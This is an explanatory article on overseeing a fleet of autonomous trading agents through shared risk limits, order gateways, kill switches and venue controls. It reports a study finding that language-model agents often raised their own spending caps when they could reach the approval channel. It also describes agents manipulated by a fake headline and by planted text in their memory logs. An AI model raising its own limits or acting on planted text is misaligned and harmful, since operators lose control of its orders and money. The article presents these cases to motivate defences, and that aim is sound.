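# Running several autonomous trading agents under one control centre: shared risk limits, kill switches and failures of oversight

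## Trading agents, venues and the control centre

A trading agent is a program that chooses and places buy and sell orders without a person approving each one. Such programs have traded shares, futures and currencies for decades, most by following fixed rules. Since about 2022, developers have also built agents around large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By autumn 2026, several retail brokers let customers connect these agents to live accounts.

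The operator is the person or firm that runs the agents and answers for their orders. A venue is an exchange, broker or on-chain market (one that runs as software on a blockchain) where an agent's orders turn into trades. An operator with one agent at one broker can follow it on the broker's own screen. This doesn't work with several agents at several venues, because each venue has records only of the orders it received. Ten agents can therefore all stay within sensible limits while together making one very large bet that no single venue's records show.

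An operator with many agents needs a control centre, the software and staff that watch all the agents, set their limits and can stop them. An agent limit caps the orders, exposure or losses of one agent, and a shared limit caps the combined exposure or losses of all of them. A kill switch is a single control that stops one, several or all agents from trading.

### One order, from decision to fill

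Suppose an operator has $1,000,000 and ten agents. Agents 1 to 4 trade shares through a stock broker, agents 5 and 6 trade on a futures exchange, agents 7 and 8 trade on crypto exchange A, and agents 9 and 10 trade on crypto exchange B. The operator has deposited $100,000 for each agent, so the stock broker holds $400,000 and each of the other three venues holds $200,000.

Suppose agent 3 decides to buy 200 shares of a company at no more than $50 each. The order starts as a message inside the operator's own system. It goes first to the order gateway, a program between the agents and the venues that checks every order. The gateway calculates how much the order would add to the exposure of agent 3 and of the whole fleet, compares both results with the limits, and either passes the order to the broker or sends back a refusal. The broker runs its own checks, such as whether the account holds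 enough money, before forwarding the order to a stock exchange.

The operator now has an open order, an instruction that is live in the market but that the operator can still cancel. A seller offers 120 shares at $50. The exchange matches the two sides, and the resulting trade is called a fill. This fill is partial because 80 shares remain on order. Agent 3 has a position, or holding, of 120 shares worth $6,000.

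Exposure is the money at risk in positions held, plus what open orders would add if they filled. Agent 3's exposure is $10,000, made up of its $6,000 position and $4,000 for the 80 shares still on order. An operator who counted only positions would miss the $4,000, which can become a position at any moment without a further decision by the agent. Fill reports also take time to arrive through the broker, so the control centre's figures always lag the market slightly.

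### Margin, leverage and hedges

A buyer who pays for shares in full can lose no more than their price, but a futures trader can lose more than the initial deposit. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Neither side pays that price at the start. Instead, each deposits a fraction of it, called the margin, as security against losses. Suppose agent 5 buys stock-index futures covering $100,000 worth of shares, and the exchange requires a 10 per cent margin. The agent deposits $10,000 but gains or loses as if it held $100,000, which is leverage of ten to one. If the index falls 5 per cent, the agent loses $5,000, half the margin. If the deposit drops below a required minimum, the operator must add money, or the broker or exchange will close the position at whatever price the market then offers. Crypto exchanges commonly close such positions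 automatically, at any hour. The control centre needs to count this position as $100,000 of exposure, whereas a display that added up deposits would show only $10,000.

A hedge is a position that offsets losses on another. Agents 7 to 10 together hold $160,000 of bitcoin. Agent 6 has sold $90,000 of bitcoin futures, a short position that gains when bitcoin falls. If bitcoin drops by 10 per cent, the four holders lose $16,000 and agent 6 makes about $9,000, so the operator loses about $7,000. The futures exchange's records show only agent 6's bet on a falling price. Someone who closed only that position because it looked risky would raise the operator's net stake in bitcoin from $70,000 to $160,000.

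### Rule-based agents and agents that use a language model

Six of the ten agents follow fixed rules. Agent 7, for example, buys bitcoin whenever the price falls 2 per cent below its average over the past day and sells when the price returns to that average. Its only inputs are prices, volumes and its own position. It can recompute its decision at every price change, many times a second. The fastest programs of this type react within millionths of a second, while others act once a day. A fixed rule produces the same orders from the same data, so the operator can test it on years of past prices and examine the worst losses before trading real money. This makes the agent predictable but not safe, because a faulty rule will repeat its mistake at every price change until someone stops it.

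Agents 3, 4, 8 and 10 use a language model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores its experiences, reasons about a decision, trades, and learns from the outcome. The agent may read news, price series and images of charts, and may keep a searchable memory of earlier episodes. Conventional quantitative models typically forecast a price or a return without a chain of reasoning. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that agentic systems differ from earlier ones more in the scope of the automation than in the sophistication of the model: earlier systems automated a narrow rule or a prediction, while agentic ones increasingly automate a workflow of several steps.

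These agents usually decide less often, because every decision needs at least one call to a model, and a call can take seconds. Robinhood, a US retail broker that opened its platform to agents in May 2026, calls its recurring instructions "Loops". A Loop can check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or run all night (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The data available to these agents has grown quickly and, according to The Information, includes technical indicators, company earnings and tax lots (records of what a customer paid for each batch of shares).

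Their behaviour is harder to predict, mainly because they read text. An operator can list the numbers that might reach agent 7 and test it on extreme ones, but nobody can list all the sentences that might reach agent 3. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three current models a position to manage and then a single fake headline. All three sold the entire position, whereas agent 7 would have done nothing until the price moved.

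Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same news can lead to different orders on two runs, and the company that supplies the model may replace it with a new version. An agent with a memory also drifts away from the version that the operator tested, so Xia and colleagues want firm risk boundaries around agents that adapt. An agent's written reasons help a supervisor only as far as they match what it did, and checking this requires a structured log of its inputs and orders. A request to look for opportunities overnight leaves the agent far more to interpret than "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an example from Robinhood's product. Robinhood (2026) warns in its launch terms that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on incomplete or outdated information.

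Past results offer less reassurance about a trading agent than about a fixed trading rule. Of the 185 studies in the survey, 80 tested an agent's trading decisions in a backtest (a replay of past prices), a simulation or a live market. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of those 80 included explicit trading costs, and 50 split their data chronologically. The chronological split matters because a language model tested on last year's market may have been trained on text about that market.

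The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. For example, Robinhood suggests having an agent use past data to test a strategy of buying oversold stocks, then deploy it. The orders are about as predictable as agent 7's if the language model writes the rule once and software then follows it, but less predictable if the model makes a new decision each time. The operator therefore needs a record of which piece of software makes the final decision on each order.

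### What the control centre displays and commands

The operator's main screen might look like this on an ordinary afternoon. A minus sign marks a short position, but exposure is shown as a positive number for both long and short positions. Each open order shown would, if filled, enlarge the position beside it.

| Agent | Venue | Kind | Position | Open orders | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
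| 1 | Stock broker | Rules | $70,000 shares | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 | Stock broker | Rules | $50,000 shares | $0 | $50,000 |
| 3 | Stock broker | Language model | $40,000 shares | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| 4 | Stock broker | Language model | $60,000 shares | $0 | $60,000 |
| 5 | Futures exchange | Rules | $100,000 stock-index futures | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 6 | Futures exchange | Rules | −$90,000 bitcoin futures | $0 | $90,000 |
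| 7 | Crypto exchange A | Rules | $30,000 bitcoin | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| 8 | Crypto exchange A | Language model | $50,000 bitcoin | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 9 | Crypto exchange B | Rules | $20,000 bitcoin | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | Crypto exchange B | Language model | $60,000 bitcoin | $0 | $60,000 |
| All | | | $570,000 | $140,000 | $710,000 |

Grouping the same figures by what the agents trade shows the operator combined positions that the individual rows do not. Agents 1 to 5 all profit when share prices rise, and together they hold $320,000 of that one bet across two venues. In bitcoin, the net position after the hedge is $70,000. If every open bitcoin order filled, it would more than double to $150,000 without any agent making a new decision.

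Besides positions, a working display needs to show each agent's profit or loss for the day, how much of its limit it has used, how many orders it sent in the last minute and how many the gateway refused, the spare margin at each venue, and the time of the last message from every agent and venue. The message times matter because, on a screen that shows only trades, an agent that has stopped sending messages looks the same as one that has found nothing to buy. For agents 3, 4, 8 and 10, staff would also want to see the current instruction and the latest written reasons.

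From the control centre, staff can change a limit, cancel open orders, halt an agent or flatten it, and they can use the kill switch on one agent, a group or the whole fleet. Halting an agent blocks new orders but leaves its existing positions as they are. Flattening it closes those positions by trading out of them. If staff halted agent 5, the operator would still hold $100,000 of stock-index futures, which would keep gaining and losing with the market, and the agent's $20,000 of open orders could still fill unless someone cancelled them. Flattening it would end the risk, but the operator would have to sell at whatever price buyers offered at the time.

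### Who runs many agents at once

Professional trading firms have run many rule-based programs on many exchanges for years. Multi-manager hedge funds such as Millennium Management and Citadel have a similar structure, but with human teams. Each team trades part of the fund's capital under its own limit, and a central risk staff monitors the fund's total risk.

Language-model agents have made less headway there. In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also raised the idea of kill switches for whole markets. Her source for how firms use AI is a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, so her statement relies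 on the industry's own account and includes no count of orders. Gong similarly argues that in the near term AI agents will mostly work as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly constrained execution tools.

Retail brokers have moved faster. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, which traded in a separate account and could trade only shares. In late September it added agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to its app, for all of its roughly 29 million customers. By then more than 150,000 customers, or about one in two hundred, had opened agent accounts through the earlier, more technical route, according to company figures that Roberts reported.

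On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, published in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agent accounts held more than $250 million. That is roughly $1,700 per account based on the September count, or less if the number of accounts kept growing in October. It is less than a tenth of one per cent of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform. Tenev also said that adoption was accelerating, which is plausible for a product five months old, but he had an incentive to tell investors so.

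Roberts reported that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. That count probably includes price checks and other requests, because if every transaction were a trade, the average agent account would be making around 200 trades a day with $1,700 in it.

These figures don't show how many customers run several agents. Robinhood's launch terms state that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. Roberts, however, thinks it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, so one person can now have agents trading at four companies. Each company can cut off an agent's access to its own accounts, but there is no total across all four unless the customer builds one.

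## Where the controls sit: accounts, keys and the order gateway

Suppose the operator wants to cap agent 3's exposure at $100,000. Staff could write that limit into the instructions the agent reads before each decision, program it into the agent's code, or set it in the order gateway. Some brokers also accept limits on an account, and exchanges apply their own. The number can be the same in every place, but each limit differs in what information it relies on, how far it can control an order, and who can change it.

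| Where the limit sits | Information it works from | What it can block | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Whatever text and figures reach the model | Nothing by force, since the model may not comply | The operator and, in effect, anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Agent's code | That agent's orders and its own record of its position | That agent's orders, if they pass through the check | Its developers, and the agent itself if it can run code on the same machine |
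| Order gateway | Orders and fills of all agents at all venues | Every order that needs the gateway's keys | Staff with access to the gateway |
| Broker | The operator's accounts at that broker | Every order for those accounts, whoever sent it | The account holder, within the broker's rules |
| Exchange | Orders and trades on that exchange | Every order that reaches it | The exchange and, for some limits, the broker |

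Crypto exchanges usually combine the last two rows, because customers keep their accounts with the exchange itself.

Only the gateway has figures for the whole fleet, so a shared limit has to be enforced there. A broker or exchange can still refuse an order after the gateway has failed, which is a good reason to set a looser limit at every venue that offers one.

### Instructions and the agent's own code

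An agent may break a limit written into its instructions, even after following it for months, because the limit is only one of many inputs that affect its decisions. Others include news written by strangers, and the agent's figure for its own position may be out of date. Its decisions can also be slow. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, an academic design in which several model-driven roles debate each trade, at more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. A stop-loss, a rule that acts once losses reach a set level, would act more than four minutes late if it depended on that debate.

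In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built a bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Boston 25 News. On 22 February, within three days of going live, the bot meant to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. The outcome suggests that no control outside the bot limited how much it could send.

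This was a payment rather than a trade, and the bot was not a customer of any of the retail brokers that now admit agents. Boston 25 News stresses that the mistake happened before anyone could react, but a cap works without anyone reacting. The bot had to be able to send money to tip people, so its owner could not simply remove that ability. A limit of $100 per transfer, applied by a wallet service outside the bot, would have allowed the tips and refused this payment, regardless of the model's output.

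A limit in the agent's code is firmer, because ordinary software blocks any order that exceeds it. But the check covers only one agent, and an operator with ten agents from several developers must maintain several versions of it. The check is also wrong if the agent's record of its position is wrong, since both belong to the same program.

Most published designs lack even this. Wang and Saxena used their framework, FARSIGHT, to rate 15 academic trading agents on robustness and security, and audited the seven that have an official code release. They had a language model go through each release three times, citing the file and line behind every finding, and settled disagreements between the runs with another reading of the cited lines. They also ran a pattern search for code that submits orders or sets risk limits.

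None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a limit on cumulative losses outside the language model. Only two contain stop-loss values. In TradingAgents, the value is a field that the model fills in as part of its report, and in FinAgent it belongs to a strategy that the program never runs. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither.

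All seven systems are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker. The audit did not cover the private code of trading firms or the retail products of 2026. The audit matters because developers build on such releases. TradingAgents, for example, had more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026. Anyone who connects one of these systems to a live account has to add the limits themselves.

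Two of the releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, also run model-written code directly on the host computer, without a sandbox (an isolated area for untrusted programs). If an operator kept the limit settings or trading account passwords on that computer, the model's code could reach them. The gateway therefore belongs on a separate machine that the agents can send requests to but cannot log in to.

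### Trading keys

A program uses a secret code, called a key, to identify itself to a venue and authorise each request. If an agent has a venue's key, it can send orders straight to that venue, and the gateway will neither check nor count them. The gateway should therefore hold all the venue keys, and each agent should have only an internal password that works nowhere else. Many venues can also tie a key to one network address, so that a copied key won't work from another machine.

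Crypto exchanges commonly let the account holder choose separately whether each key can read balances, place orders or withdraw money. An agent needs only the first two to trade. If its key cannot withdraw, the agent can still lose the deposit through bad trades, but neither the agent nor a thief who has copied the key can send the money to an outside account. Staff make withdrawals under their own login, which no agent uses.

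Retail brokers may decide for the customer which commands an agent can use. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten commands for connected agents in June 2026. Seven retrieve information such as prices, positions and past orders, and the other three test, place or cancel an order. None transfers or withdraws money. This protects the customer while the list stays the same, but Robinhood says it will add commands, so an operator has to check each addition.

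On a blockchain, anyone with a wallet's private key can sign any transaction from it without going through a broker, and an ordinary wallet has no setting that allows trades but forbids transfers. Google Cloud describes two arrangements. In one, a third-party agent controls the private key to users' delegated funds. In the other, the agent only drafts transactions, and the user signs them with a key that the agent never has. With the second arrangement, the operator can add a gateway that checks each draft against the limits before signing it. This arrangement is slower, and if a person has to sign every transaction, the agent no longer trades autonomously in the sense used here.

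### Separately funded accounts

If the operator's $400,000 at the stock broker sits in one account, the broker won't stop agent 3 from spending the $100,000 meant for agent 1. With four accounts of $100,000 each, the broker will refuse agent 3's orders once the money in that agent's account is gone, even if the gateway is down and the agent has lost track of its position. Separate accounts also make the records clearer. When two agents share an account and both buy the same stock, the broker shows one combined holding, and the operator has to work out from the order history which agent bought what.

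Losses on futures can exceed the deposit. At agent 5's margin of 10 per cent, $100,000 would support $1,000,000 of contracts. If the index fell 15 per cent overnight, before the exchange could close the position, the agent would lose $150,000, and the operator would owe $50,000 on top of the deposit. A futures account therefore needs a limit on exposure as well as a fixed amount of cash.

Splitting the money also has drawbacks. A profit in one account does not count as margin in another, so an exchange may close agent 5's position even though agent 6 has spare cash. Brokers may also limit the number of accounts. Robinhood allows a customer up to ten individual investing accounts, including the agent's account, according to its *Agentic Trading overview*.

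### A record of fills from the venue

Every exposure limit depends on knowing the current position, and the agent is an unreliable source for it. In the earlier example, agent 3 ordered 200 shares and received 120. If it missed the fill report, or if its language model recorded in its memory that the whole order had been filled, the agent would keep trading as if it owned 200. Outsiders may also be able to manipulate such a memory, as Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents stores past decisions in a log where planted text can pass for a real entry.

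The control centre should therefore collect fills directly from each venue, using its own read-only key, and calculate positions from them. The gateway can number every order before sending it, and most venues return that number with the fill. Staff or a program can then compare the orders the gateway passed, the fills the venue reports and the position the agent reports.

If the agent's figure differs from the venue's, the usual cause is a lost message or an error in the agent's memory, and the gateway should use the venue's figure while someone investigates. A fill without a gateway label is more serious, because it means someone or something traded on the account without going through the gateway. Staff should respond by halting the agents on that account and replacing the key.

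Robinhood records all orders from a connected agent in the account's activity list and the customer's order history, which can be used for such a comparison. Robinhood says its support staff can also review what a customer asked an agent to do alongside what the agent did. This helps in a later dispute but does not block an order.

### Positions at other venues

Suppose the operator caps exposure at $150,000 at each of the two crypto exchanges. Agents 7 and 8 have $130,000 of exposure on exchange A, and agents 9 and 10 have $110,000 on exchange B, so both accounts are within their caps. All four agents trade bitcoin, so together they could build a $300,000 bet on it without either exchange refusing an order, because neither has the other's records.

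Lower caps don't solve this. If the operator wanted to limit total bitcoin exposure to $200,000 and gave each exchange half, agents 7 and 8 would have to stop at $100,000 even when agents 9 and 10 held nothing.

Limits on individual exchanges can also fail when an agent removes a hedge. If agent 6 bought back its bitcoin futures, a limit on the futures exchange would always let the order through, because the order appears to reduce risk there. A gateway that adds up bitcoin positions across all venues can detect that the order more than doubles the operator's net stake, and refuse it.

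Venue caps are still useful as a second barrier. If the gateway failed completely, the two $150,000 caps would limit bitcoin exposure on the crypto exchanges to $300,000, which is more than the operator wanted but less than the agents could reach with borrowed money.

### Robinhood's agent account

Robinhood's main control is the separate agent account. A connected agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there, and Robinhood warns customers in its agent agreement not to deposit more than they are prepared to lose. However, according to the *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the positions, balances, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once the customer shares this data with an outside AI company, that company's terms apply to it.

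The customer can also review trades before they go through. Robinhood says on its product page that these approvals are on by default, and Finder, a comparison site, says the default applies to agents that customers build inside the Robinhood app. An agent connected from outside can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. For outside agents, then, approval seems to depend at least partly on the agent's instructions, which are the weakest place to put a control.

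The customer receives a notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Disconnecting is closer to halting the agent than to flattening its positions, so the customer keeps the shares and should cancel any open orders by hand. Robinhood warns that agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time, and the disconnect button helps only if someone notices the problem and presses it.

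Robinhood's announcement and guides do not mention a maximum size for a single trade or an automatic stop at a given loss. If no such limits exist, an agent could put the whole deposit into one company's stock with a single order. The agent credit card that Robinhood launched on the same day does have a spending limit, which only the customer controls.

Robinhood gives someone who runs several agents a partial control centre. Its app shows outside agents next to those built within it, but does not cover agents at other companies. Robinhood leaves the operator to provide trade caps, a total across platforms and a way to stop the agents elsewhere.

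A gateway is also harder to insert here. Customers who follow Robinhood's guides connect an AI program such as Claude or ChatGPT directly to the broker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to other software. Orders go from the agent to the broker without passing any of the operator's own checks. An operator could connect a gateway to Robinhood and let the agents reach only the gateway, but would have to build the gateway and confirm that the broker's terms allow this arrangement.

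### Coinbase's Agent Controls

Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, opened to agents in June 2026. Customers could let an agent use either an isolated portfolio or their main account, and Coinbase promised that they would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size and a spending limit. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported that the limits arrived on 11 November, so agents traded for about five months before customers could set them.

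The Paypers, a payments news site, gives the fullest description. Customers can cap the dollar size of each trade and the total amount an agent trades in 24 hours, and Coinbase does not execute trades that would exceed either cap. A third control, auto-stop, halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost more than a percentage the customer chooses, such as 5 per cent. Trading stays off until the customer turns it back on in the Coinbase app. The limits run on Coinbase's servers, outside the agent, so they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions or its code fails.

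Suppose agent 8 had a cap of $5,000 per trade and $20,000 per day, and a fault made it keep trying to buy bitcoin. Coinbase would accept four orders of $5,000 and refuse the fifth. If nobody noticed, the agent could buy another $20,000 of bitcoin each day, for a total of $140,000 after a week. These caps slow the growth of a position and give staff time to react, but they don't limit its final size. If sales count towards the daily total, as the phrase "amount traded" suggests, an agent that has used up its daily limit on purchases cannot sell, and a person has to do it.

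Auto-stop halts trading but does not close the position. Operators also need to know what starting point Coinbase measures losses from, because a portfolio that has grown will be 5 per cent below its peak long before it is 5 per cent below the original deposit.

Auto-stop can act on a misleading loss when the operator's hedges are on other venues. Suppose exchange A applied a 5 per cent auto-stop to the $200,000 that agents 7 and 8 share. A fall of just over 12.5 per cent in bitcoin would trigger it, because the two agents would lose about $10,000 on their $80,000 of bitcoin. Agents 9 and 10 would lose the same amount on exchange B, but agent 6 would gain $11,250 on its futures. The operator would be down about $8,750, less than 1 per cent of the $1,000,000. Exchange A would still halt agents 7 and 8, while agents 9 and 10 carried on, as would agent 6, whose hedge would now matter most.

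A fourth control will let customers choose which products an agent may trade, for example shares but not derivatives. The summary of Coinbase's November release already mentioned this choice, but The Paypers and PYMNTS reported that it was still to come. Before relying on a control, an operator should send a small test order that the control ought to refuse.

Coinbase's product is also meant for payments, which a trading agent does not need to make. At the launch, The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* mentioned withdrawal limits among the planned settings. An agent that only trades should have a withdrawal limit of zero.

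An operator with agents at both Coinbase and Robinhood can set a daily cap and a loss threshold at Coinbase, but must rely mainly on the deposit and the approvals at Robinhood. According to a comparison published by Boston 25 News, Public requires the customer to approve each agent before it goes live, while Webull connects agents directly to the customer's primary account and describes no separate account for them. No single setting works across all four companies, so any uniform limit on agents has to come from the operator's own gateway.

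### Who can raise a limit

A cap on Coinbase's servers protects the customer only as long as the agent cannot change it. The customer changes the cap in the app or on the website, after logging in with a password and a second proof of identity. The agent can tell the customer where the settings are but has no command to alter them. If the customer gives the agent access to that login, the agent could change the cap itself.

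*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents often raised their own spending caps when they had access to the channel through which a person approves changes. An agent must therefore have no means of changing its own limits, including access to the settings, the login that protects them or any channel through which someone confirms a change. Instructing the agent not to touch the limits is no substitute, since the instruction works only if the agent obeys it.

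The rule also applies to money. When the deposit is the cap, anyone who can add to it can raise the cap, so an agent should not have permission to move funds into its own account. An automatic top-up has much the same effect, because it would keep adding money to the account of an agent that keeps losing.

An agent that halts itself or asks for a lower limit may miss a profitable trade, but it cannot increase the operator's exposure that way. The gateway can therefore accept such requests automatically and send every request for a higher limit to a person, who decides using the venue's records, not just the agent's explanation.

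Operators who use AI to write software can accidentally give it control over the risk limits. A coding agent that maintains the order gateway can change any limit in it, even if the trading agents cannot. A staff member needs to review the coding agent's changes before they go live, and the agent should have no access to the running gateway or its keys.

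## Setting each agent's limit and the limit for all

Someone must choose a limit before a gateway can enforce it. The right limit for agent 3 depends on which mistakes the operator wants to catch and on how the other nine agents trade.

### Kinds of limit

An agent needs several limits, because each one misses faults that another would catch. The amounts below are examples for an agent with $100,000.

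| Limit | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | No order above $10,000 | An extra zero, or a model that puts everything into one purchase | Many small orders for the same share |
| Order rate | No more than 20 orders a minute | A program stuck in a loop | One very large order, or a slow loop |
| Exposure | No more than $80,000 in positions and open orders | Small orders that build up into a large position | Constant buying and selling that loses a little each time |
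| Daily loss | Halt after a loss of $2,000 in one day | A bad strategy or faulty data, once it has cost money | Smaller losses that recur day after day |
| Fall from peak value | Halt at 10% below the account's highest value | Losses that build up over weeks | A loss that is still within the 10% |

An agent could order $200,000 of shares in a minute without breaking the size or rate limit, but the exposure limit would stop it at $80,000.

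FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, recommends that the gateway check an order again whenever the agent changes it. Otherwise, an agent could place an order for 10 shares and then raise it to 10,000. The gateway should also refuse every order in a product that has no size limit. FIA also recommends a price check, which refuses orders too far from the current market price. This would stop an agent from offering $500 for a $50 share, but it wouldn't stop a foolish purchase at $50.

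An order-size limit has to fit the agent's normal trading. If agent 3's largest order in the past year was $6,000, a $10,000 limit would stop a $60,000 order caused by an extra zero, but a $5 million limit would let it through. Merrill Lynch set some of its limits too loosely to stop faulty orders. FIA wants staff who don't trade to manage the limits where possible, because a trader gains from a looser limit.

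The fall from peak value, usually called the drawdown, needs an exact definition. *A nonlinear optimisation model for constructing minimal drawdown portfolios* (2019) gives the example of a portfolio that starts at 50, rises to 90 and falls back to 60. Its drawdown is 30 divided by 90, or 33.3 per cent, even though it is worth more than at the start.

A daily limit and a drawdown limit can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent loses 1.9 per cent of its value every day. A daily limit of 2 per cent never halts it, and after ten days it has lost 17.5 per cent. A drawdown limit of 10 per cent halts it on the sixth day. The drawdown limit works only if staff keep the old peak when they restart the agent, because a new peak would let it lose another 10 per cent.

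Both loss limits should include losses on positions the agent still holds. If the gateway counted only completed trades, an agent could avoid its limit by never selling anything that had fallen. Crypto markets never close, so the operator also has to choose what hour a new day begins.

### Why losses can exceed a loss limit

Suppose agent 5 holds $100,000 of stock-index futures over a weekend and has a daily loss limit of $2,000. Bad news arrives on Sunday, and the market reopens 5 per cent lower. The agent has lost $5,000 at the first available price. The gateway halts the agent immediately, but nobody could have sold at a loss of only $2,000, because no trade took place at 2 per cent down.

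A loss limit is therefore a trigger, the point at which the control centre acts. To guarantee a maximum loss, the operator has to restrict the size of the position before the price moves. *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (2023) proves the exact condition, extending earlier work by Hsieh and Barmish. For an agent that only buys, and ignoring interest, it comes to this:

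largest safe position = loss still allowed ÷ worst possible fall in one step

A step is the time between one chance to trade and the next. Suppose agent 8's account is at its peak of $100,000, its maximum drawdown is 10 per cent, and bitcoin can fall at most 20 per cent in one step. The agent can lose $10,000, so it may hold at most $10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000 of bitcoin. After it has lost $5,000, it can lose only $5,000 more, so it may hold at most $25,000. An agent that always stays within this maximum cannot breach its drawdown limit, but one that exceeds it even once could.

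The guarantee holds only if no fall is worse than the one assumed. If bitcoin dropped 30 per cent in one step, the $50,000 position would lose $15,000. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) covers the same problem for several assets, and its guarantee is also limited to the price paths allowed by its model. A slow agent needs a larger assumed fall than a fast one, since prices can move further in four minutes than in a millisecond.

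The drawback of this protection is that an agent close to its limit can hardly trade. At a loss of $9,000, agent 8 may hold only $5,000 of bitcoin, so a 10 per cent rise earns back $500. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) describes a "dead zone" just above the stop level, where a portfolio carries so little risk that it can become virtually stuck. It also concludes that in practice only a portfolio with no risk is certain never to reach its stop.

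### Five agents with a 2 per cent limit each

Retail traders faced the problem of combined losses well before language-model agents existed, because many run several rule-based programs on one account. In *RiskGate*, Rechia describes five such programs, each of which stops after losing 2 per cent in a day. When one reaches its limit and stops, the other four receive no signal and keep losing, and the account ends the day down 6 to 8 per cent. If all five reached their limits, the loss would be 10 per cent, or more if prices jumped.

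A 2 per cent loss limit can refer to the whole account or to each program's share of it. On a $100,000 account split equally among five programs, 2 per cent of the whole account allows each program to lose $2,000, or $10,000 for all five. If the limit is 2 per cent of each program's own $20,000, each can lose $400, or $2,000 for all five. The smaller limit protects the account but may stop the programs on ordinary days. Writing every loss limit in dollars removes the ambiguity.

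Rechia's other cases involve no faulty program. One program trades the euro against the dollar, another the pound against the dollar, and a third the dollar against the yen. On the same day, all three buy dollars, each at full size. Every trade is within its program's rules, but the account now holds a bet on the dollar about three times as large as any one program would have made.

### The combined risk of many agents

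Losses add up more when the agents lose on the same days. Suppose a larger operator has ten agents with $1,000,000 each. Each agent's daily profit or loss has a volatility (standard deviation) of $10,000, so on about two days in three the agent makes or loses less than that. The correlation r measures how closely two agents' results move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one gains whenever the other loses.

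Take two agents whose results on a given day are a and b, and assume that both average zero over time. The square of their combined result is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

If both agents have volatility s, then a² and b² each average s², and ab averages rs². With N agents, the square of the total contains N terms like a². It also contains N(N − 1) terms like ab, because each agent pairs with every other one and each pair appears twice. The average square is therefore Ns² + N(N − 1)rs², and its square root is the combined volatility:

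combined volatility = s × √(N + N(N − 1)r)

If ten agents each carry $10,000 of risk and their results are uncorrelated, their combined risk is $10,000 × √10, or about $31,600. If the correlation between each pair of agents, r, is 0.3, the combined risk is $10,000 × √37, or about $60,800. It rises to about $95,400 at r = 0.9 and to $100,000 if the agents are perfectly correlated.

A related formula converts the same information into an effective number of independent agents:

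effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Combined daily volatility of ten agents | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31,600 | 10 |
| 0.3 | $60,800 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | $67,800 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | $85,400 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | $95,400 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.3, ten agents spread risk no better than about three unrelated ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is 3.3. Combined volatility rises fastest at low correlations. Raising r from 0 to 0.3 nearly doubles it, whereas raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only about an eighth.

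Both formulas assume that every agent has the same volatility and every pair the same correlation. In a real fleet both vary, and a hedge such as agent 6's bitcoin futures is negatively correlated with the positions it protects. The control centre can still do the full calculation by adding up the pairs using their actual volatilities and correlations.

### How alike language-model agents are

Separate agents may make many of the same mistakes if they run on the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on quiz questions with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market they formed picked the right answer 67.6 per cent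 of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2 per cent. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better either.

Some changes made the agents less alike. When Begin and colleagues used models from four different families, the correlation between families was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, had nearly the same effect, cutting the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. More randomness in the models' answers also helped, but the correlation was still 0.54 at the highest setting that preserved accuracy.

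Much of the similarity came from training. Many chatbot models go through a stage that teaches them to favour the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. An operator who picks two differently named models may therefore still get similar errors if their developers trained them similarly.

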